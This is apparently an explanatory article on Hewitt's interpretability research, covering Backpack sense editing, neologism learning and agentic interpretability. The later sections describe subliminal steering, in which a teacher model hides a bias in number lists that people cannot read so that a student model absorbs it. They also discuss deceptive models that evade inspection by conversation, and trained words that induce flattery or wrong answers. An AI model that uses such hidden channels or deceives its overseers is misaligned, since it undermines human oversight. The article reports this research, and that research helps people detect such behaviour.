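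Under the strictest limit, sense finetuning raised the 170-million-parameter Backpack's average success rate by 4.8 percentage points, from 29.6%. Finetuning the whole model raised it by 0.3 points, and LoRA, a common method that trains small additions to selected parts of a network, raised it by 0.1. Most of the improvement from sense finetuning came from two datasets, with gains of 12.0 points for gender and 10.6 for grammar. The average gain on the other four was about 1.6 points. Among those four, success on capitals rose only from 9.9% to 12.5%.

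### Passing corrections to a larger model

Most large models have no sense vectors to edit. Hewitt and colleagues therefore finetuned the small Backpack and added the resulting changes to the predictions of GPT-J-6B, an open Transformer 35 times its size:

$$p_{\text{edited GPT-J}}\propto p_{\text{GPT-J}}\left(\frac{p_{\text{edited Backpack}}}{p_{\text{original Backpack}}}\right)^{\beta}$$

If the edit doubles the Backpack's probability for "Yaren" and $\beta$ is 1, GPT-J's probability for "Yaren" also doubles, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. GPT-J itself does not change. Running the edited and original Backpacks together costs little more than running one, because both use the same weights. The table compares the average gains in percentage points:

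| Limit on added loss | Backpack: full / LoRA / senses | GPT-J: full / LoRA / Backpack's changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.7 / 3.4 / 8.6 | 11.5 / 10.8 / 8.3 |
| 0.01% | 0.8 / 0.6 / 6.0 | 2.3 / 6.1 / 5.6 |
| 0.001% | 0.3 / 0.1 / 4.8 | 0.0 / 1.0 / 4.1 |

The changes borrowed from a Backpack worked best for GPT-J only under the strictest limit on added loss. Under looser limits, finetuning GPT-J directly gave better results. The method therefore suits small corrections that should disturb the model very little, but the results don't show that a Backpack is better for large corrections.

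An edit can also change predictions that should stay the same. A model that has learned Japan's capital should still predict "Kyoto" in a sentence about the city's temples. On texts of this kind, sense finetuning under the loosest limit raised the Backpack's average loss from 24.8 to about 27.0, mostly in the stereotype and grammar datasets. The other two methods caused little or no increase. Under the strictest limit, sense finetuning caused no increase either, in the Backpack or in the combination with GPT-J.

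No method did well on new entities. The best gain for the Backpack was 1.1 points, from full finetuning under the loosest limit, and the borrowed changes did not improve GPT-J under any limit. The task may have been unusually hard, since GPT-4 wrote the training paragraphs and they did not necessarily contain the facts in the test.

MEMIT, a method for editing Transformers, corrects facts much better when the user marks the person or thing to edit. Hewitt and colleagues tested it with and without this marking on Pythia, a family of open models. On the 6.9-billion-parameter version, under the middle limit, marking the entity raised MEMIT's gain from 2.7 points to 21.0 on capitals, from 1.7 to 21.8 on company heads and from 7.3 to 32.2 on gender. The gains with marking are larger than any that sense finetuning achieved on the same datasets, though the models differ. Even with the entity marked,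 MEMIT gained only 0.8 points on stereotypes and lost 0.2 on grammar. Sense finetuning is more useful for corrections like these, which don't fit the pattern of a fact about a subject.

### Larger models and successors

Hewitt and his co-authors could not train larger Backpacks in 2023 and said it was uncertain whether the design would remain competitive at larger sizes. The largest published Backpacks appear to be those in *Multilinguality as Sense Adaptation* (Cruz, Adelani and Aji, 2026). The study trained English Backpacks around Transformers of 124, 345 and 762 million parameters, then adapted them to other languages using translated sentences. In Indonesian and Swahili, average accuracy on three tests rose by about 2.2 points from the smallest model to the largest. But the study did not compare the larger Backpacks with ordinary Transformers trained in the same way, so it does not show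 whether the design remains competitive.

Cruz and colleagues also tested the Swahili Backpack with only the most heavily weighted sense of each word, and its loss rose from 2.98 to 8.77. A single sense may be readable and easy to edit, but the model's predictions depend on blending many of them.

Converting an existing model into a Backpack has made it much worse at predicting text. Cruz and Aji (2026), in *Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces*, tried it on SmolLM2, a Transformer with 360 million parameters, and its perplexity rose from 25.1 to at least 196. Freezing the original network during the conversion did not prevent this. They suspect that a limited number of sense vectors cannot represent everything the model uses for prediction. In SmolLM2, the best 32 directions captured 84.9% of the variation in its final vectors, and capturing 95% took 287 directions. They note that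 this does not prove conversion impossible, because the available sense vectors change with the text.

Their alternative leaves the model as it is and adds a weighted sum of sense vectors $M$ to its own final vector $B$:

$$H=B+gM$$

The number $g$ starts at zero, and training determines how far it moves. Perplexity stayed at 25.09. Strengthening one automatically chosen sense made suitable substitutes for a word more likely in 89.8% of 5,161 cases, but on average by only about 0.1%. The model can still make most of its prediction through $B$, so this design loses the Backpack's guarantee that every prediction passes through the sense vectors. The effect was also weaker in a larger version with 1.7 billion parameters, where $g$ moved less far from zero and even the best choice of sense had about half the effect it had in the smaller model. Cruz and Aji think the stronger model needed the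 added path less, and suggest rewarding the model for using it during training.

In 2026 Guide Labs introduced *Steerling-8B*, an interpretable model with a different architecture from the 2023 Backpack and about 47 times as many parameters (8 billion). Users can trace its output to the input text, to human-readable concepts and to training data. They can also strengthen or weaken a concept's influence without retraining the model, whereas a Backpack is controlled through sense vectors tied to individual words.

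Guide Labs argues, against the usual assumption, that a model can be made interpretable without becoming less capable. Its *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reported that interpretability and capability improved together across a thousandfold range of training compute. The technical report of the same title (2026) puts Steerling-8B within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. Because those models had more training, the gap does not show how much interpretability itself affects performance. Guide Labs calls the model inherently interpretable, a label that Hewitt and his co-authors declined to give the Backpack because they believe no architecture deserves it.

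## What does Hewitt now argue that understanding AI requires?

In his biography for the 2024 talk on discovery and design, Hewitt said he wanted models to be more "understandable, diagnosable, and fixable". Looking for structure in existing models helps researchers diagnose problems, and designing models with editable parts helps them fix those problems.

People still have to interpret a model designed this way. Hewitt and his co-authors declined to call the Backpack inherently interpretable because an architecture only gives people tools, which may or may not suit their goals. They instead claimed a guarantee about how each sense vector contributes to a prediction. The value of that guarantee depends on how specialised the vectors are, and someone must still work out what each one represents. For example, researchers who describe sense 10 of "nurse" as a gender stereotype are applying a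 human label to a very long list of word scores.

Since 2025 Hewitt has argued that such labels are a large part of the problem. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) call for neologisms, new words for human concepts that machines should learn or machine concepts that people should learn. All three were at Google DeepMind when they wrote it. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted it as a position paper, a format for arguments more than results.

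### Why new words?

Hewitt and colleagues start from the premise that people and machines divide the world into different concepts. Some concepts are common to both, while others belong only to people or only to machines. They expect that even concepts that seem shared, such as positive sentiment or good code, would turn out to differ on close inspection.

Their best evidence comes from board games. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in the second game surprised experts, who still have no general account of the idea behind it. Lisa Schut and others later extracted unfamiliar chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters. A machine can therefore have concepts that the best human players lack, and those players can learn some of them. Language models learn from human writing, so it is less clear how many such concepts they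 have.

If the concepts differ, understanding a model becomes a problem of communication, which people usually solve by naming things. A useful name has the right level of abstraction. Nobody would reuse a word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table, while "thing" applies to so much that it conveys little. Hewitt and colleagues think a complete account of a network's mechanisms is similarly too detailed, and tests of a model's inputs and outputs are too coarse.

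They also hope that new words will keep researchers from seeing what they want to see. In 2017 OpenAI researchers found that a single unit in a neural network tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and they named it the "sentiment neuron". A label such as $\text{sentiment}_M$ would have made it clearer that the machine's concept might differ from the human one. The position paper cites Hewitt's control tasks as an earlier warning about this bias, and his structural probe as an example of the search for human-like structure in machines.

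### Do the replies to critics succeed?

One opposing view is that larger models will come to share human concepts without any new words, since models have already progressed from barely coherent paragraphs to poetry and working code. Hewitt and colleagues reply that superhuman systems will widen the gap between human and machine concepts, because people by definition don't know how to do what they cannot do. They add that models will probably always react to some inputs in ways people cannot reason about, such as a meaningless word that defeats a model's safety training. The chess study supports them, but superhuman skill does not always involve an unfamiliar concept. Calculators, for example, outperform everyone at multiplication, a concept people already have.

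Critics might also say that existing words are enough, since a long description can express anything a new word can. Hewitt and colleagues largely accept this, but reply that long descriptions are clumsy and hard to combine. Without the word "house", people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and they could not form "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is a good argument that new words are convenient, but it doesn't establish the claim in the paper's title that people can't understand AI with the words they have.

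Hewitt and colleagues doubt that anyone could produce what other researchers want, an exhaustive map of a model's internal parts and their functions, for a very large model. They point out that biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* and still do not understand it in a meaningful way. The comparison is imperfect, because researchers can read and change every number in a neural network, and biologists cannot do the equivalent with a worm.

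Some large research teams have since lowered their ambitions for such maps. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that Anthropic's team had moved from trying to fully explain networks' mechanisms towards safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months, and towards studying models at other levels of abstraction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and others, had described a similar change in a Google DeepMind team. Both teams gave practical reasons, so their decisions support the doubts about a complete map more than the argument for new words.

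Hewitt and colleagues finally respond to the view that the ideal explanation would have as little abstraction as possible. They ask where such an explanation should stop, since below a network's layers and units are its code, the silicon it runs on and eventually atoms. This argument refutes an extreme position that few researchers hold. People who study circuits inside networks also choose a level of abstraction, and the disagreement is about which level is most useful.

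### Teaching a frozen model one word

The position paper included a method for creating neologisms. Researchers add a new word $w$ to a model's vocabulary and put it in requests such as "Give me a $w$ answer". They pair each request $x$ with a preferred answer $y_c$ and a rejected one $y_r$, then train only the new word's vector $E_w$:

$$\min_{E_w}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(x,y_c,y_r)\right]$$

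The loss $\mathcal{L}$ falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Everything else stays frozen, so the model behaves exactly as before unless someone uses the word.

In one small test, Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma, an open model from Google, to guess a number from 1 to 9. Gemma nearly always chose 5 or 7, so 100 guesses gave it only about a 20% chance of finding a randomly chosen number. Uniformly random guessing would reach 69% after 10 guesses. Gemma's guesses became much more varied when the prompt included a neologism, a new word trained to mean "diverse".

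Another test tried to capture one of the machine's own concepts. Gemma scored several of its own answers to each question, and the researchers trained a new word, $\text{good}_M$, to favour the highest-scoring ones. Gemma later gave an average of 3.8 out of 5 to answers requested as "extremely $\text{good}_M$" and 3.2 to those requested as "extremely not $\text{good}_M$", although training had never included the negative. The new word therefore carried some information about how Gemma scores answers. But the test compared the word with its negation, so it does not show that $\text{good}_M$ works better than plain "good".

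Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method more thoroughly, and ICLR, another leading conference, published the work in 2026. They used Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small version of the model, and seven simple concepts. For each concept they trained a word on 2,100 examples. A stronger model had written the example answers, following plain instructions such as to flatter the user. The score is the share of the gap between Gemma's normal answers and the training examples that the new word closes:

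$$\text{gap closed}=\frac{\text{score with the word}-\text{normal score}}{\text{score of the examples}-\text{normal score}}$$

Gemma's normal answers, for example, averaged 778 words, and the examples of long answers averaged 1,512. With the word for "long", Gemma's answers averaged about 1,040 words, or 36% of the way from its normal length to that of the examples. A result above 100% means Gemma's answers went further than the examples.

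| Concept | New word (%) | Description of the word (%) | Best single synonym (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 36 | 39 | 24 |
| Short answer | 105 | 110 | 58 |
| One sentence | 98 | 98 | 86 |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103 | 32 | 5 |
| Flattery | 103 | 100 | 33 |
| Refusal | 95 | 76 | 44 |
| Wrong answer | 103 | 127 | 24 |
| Average | 92 | 83 | 39 |

The researchers got the descriptions in the table by asking Gemma twelve questions about each new word. When they asked about the word for wrong answers, Gemma's reply included the phrase "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers", although its training examples had contained no descriptions. A larger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, condensed the replies for each word into one instruction, which the researchers then used in place of the word.

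The 83% average is impressive, but it may overstate how well Gemma can describe its own behaviour. Gemini read whole replies, which can display a habit without describing it. Hewitt and colleagues suspected this had happened with the word for frequent use of "like", since Gemini may have inferred the habit from how often Gemma wrote "like".

### The strange case of "lack"

After training a word to produce one-sentence answers, the researchers informally asked Gemma for ten synonyms, one of which was "lack". When they asked for "a lack answer" in ordinary English, the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Gemma's "lack" recipe for tiramisu named mascarpone, coffee and ladyfingers and added "Repeat". The word also shortened Gemini-2.5-Flash's median answer from 37 sentences to 4.

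Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that people see as unrelated to the neologism but that has the same effect on a machine. Asking for an "unrivaled" answer closed 25% of the gap for flattery, and asking for a "statement" closed 86% of the gap for single sentences, though a person might guess that "statement" would work. These cases are good evidence that models respond to some English words in ways people would not expect. But they reveal an unfamiliar use of a word for an ordinary human concept, brevity.

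The seven concepts give little support to the larger claim about machine concepts, because people chose all of them and could already express them in English. They had to do so to tell the stronger model what to write. The experiment does show that a new word can convey a human concept to a machine. It also shows the value of a short, precise word, since asking Gemma for a "lengthy" answer closed only 13% of the gap for long text, and asking for a "detailed" one made its answers slightly shorter. But a fuller description in ordinary English did as well as the new word in four of the seven cases, as critics who think existing words are enough would predict.

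Another experiment tested something closer to a machine concept. An answer counted as "likely" if Gemini gave it a higher probability than a reference answer, which no reader could judge by eye. Gemma produced such answers 28% of the time with five examples in the prompt and 67% of the time with a neologism. The researchers had trained this neologism together with others for "short" and "numerical". When they asked for all three properties at once, the neologisms scored 0.48 on a combined measure of success and the examples scored 0.39. For "short" alone, the examples worked better, at 92% against 74%.

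Gemma could therefore follow a concept that another machine defined. The experiment did not measure whether a person learned anything about "likely" from the word. The case for machine concepts depends on people learning from them, and the chess study with four grandmasters remains the better evidence that they can.

### Asking the model to be the teacher

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, proposed a way for people to learn such concepts. In agentic interpretability, a language model actively helps a person to understand it over a long conversation, tracking what the person knows and adapting its explanations. The paper contains no experiments but describes imagined cases. In one, a chess system might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions, give a new concept a name such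 as "super_chess_37", and set puzzles that lead the player towards it.

The proposal includes a test of the person's understanding, which the neologism experiments lacked. Suppose a machine concept is a function $f$ that assigns a value to each input, such as whether the model would refuse a request. After the conversation, the person predicts the value for new inputs, and researchers compare the predictions with $f(x)$. If they cannot query $f$ directly, they can measure a practical result, such as whether a chess player's rating improves. Tests with people are expensive and hard to repeat, because each person's replies change the explanation. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models as stand-ins for people during development, while keeping human understanding as the final goal.

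They accept that conversation is a poor way to catch a deceptive model, and recommend inspecting the network directly for high-stakes safety work. Researchers might combine the two by changing a model's internal activity while asking it to explain what has changed, much as neurosurgeons talk to patients who are awake during an operation. A deceptive model would then have to keep its explanation consistent with what the researchers could see. They don't test this idea in the paper. Conversation alone may also reveal less as models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

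Even an honest model may be a bad teacher, because models have little insight into why they succeed or fail. Kim and colleagues, who make this point, compare them to native speakers, who often cannot state the rules of their own grammar. They also concede that human and machine concepts do not separate cleanly, since a model's concept of a good answer comes partly from the people who trained it and wrote the prompt. The position paper's two sets, $H$ and $M$, therefore look like a convenient simplification.

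In a talk on 10 October 2025, Hewitt linked interpretability to alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. The INTERPLAY Workshop, part of the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM), lists the talk as "Interplay research is alignment research with a big bet". On his homepage, Hewitt adds "[interpretability]" after "Interplay".

### Hidden signals and hard-to-read reasoning

Hewitt's Columbia lab produced two papers in 2026, each by Hewitt and one of his students. *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) studied how one model can influence another through data that seems unrelated to the effect. In 2025, Alex Cloud and others had told a "teacher" model to love owls and asked it for lists of numbers. A "student" model finetuned on those lists also began to favour owls, although the numbers looked random to people.

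Morgulis and Hewitt replaced the instruction to the teacher with a steering vector $v$, trained to make the model produce a chosen word or sentence. They added it to the teacher's internal vectors $h$ in a range of layers $\ell$ while the teacher wrote its numbers:

$$h^{(\ell)}\leftarrow h^{(\ell)}+\alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. They finetuned student models on 10,000 of the resulting lists and tested nine animals and eight statements, such as "Barack Obama is the CEO of Apple". Steering passed on the bias more strongly than instructions did in all four models. For animals, instructions had a meaningful effect in only one model. The probability of the full statements rose consistently but stayed low, so students seldom produced them.

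Finetuning also shifted the students' internal vectors towards $v$, mainly in the layers where the researchers had steered the teacher. The numbers encoded $v$ precisely enough for the researchers to largely recover it. They froze the student model and trained a single new vector to help it reproduce the lists, and this vector pointed in nearly the same direction as $v$. When they added it to the model and asked neutral questions such as "Who are you?", the hidden bias often appeared explicitly in the replies. GPT-4o could usually describe the bias from these replies, though somewhat less successfully for statements than for animals.

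The recovery method assumes that someone created the data by steering in this particular way, so it is not a general detector of hidden biases. In early experiments, it failed when the teacher had received an instruction instead. Results also varied between random seeds. The lists are still a striking example of information that a machine can use and people cannot read, although the encoded content is again a human phrase that the researchers chose.

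Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, asked whether models reason well when recalling facts. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers train them to do this largely on mathematics and code. Adding "think step-by-step" to factual questions raised scores by an average of 0.8 percentage points across four models and two sets of questions. On mathematics, scores fell slightly for three of the models but rose by 1.2 points for GPT-5.2.

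Ma and Hewitt then trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B by rewarding correct answers to trivia questions. The reward depended on the final answer and its format, and ignored the quality of the reasoning. The share of correct answers rose on new trivia questions and, by smaller amounts, on other tests:

| Test | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.1 | 70.0 |
| Natural Questions | 30.7 | 34.9 |
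| HotpotQA | 25.5 | 27.6 |
| SimpleQA | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| StrategyQA | 71.5 | 74.5 |

All the gains except the one on SimpleQA were statistically significant. Finetuning the model on its own successful reasoning helped less, reaching 63.8% on TriviaQA.

The trained model's written reasoning was slightly longer, averaging 107 tokens instead of 94, but Ma and Hewitt could not see that it was consistently better. In many cases where the trained model was right and the original wrong, the trained model simply named the correct answer sooner. They suggest that the right reasoning for recalling a fact is whatever leads the model to produce that fact, whether or not a person can follow the reasoning.
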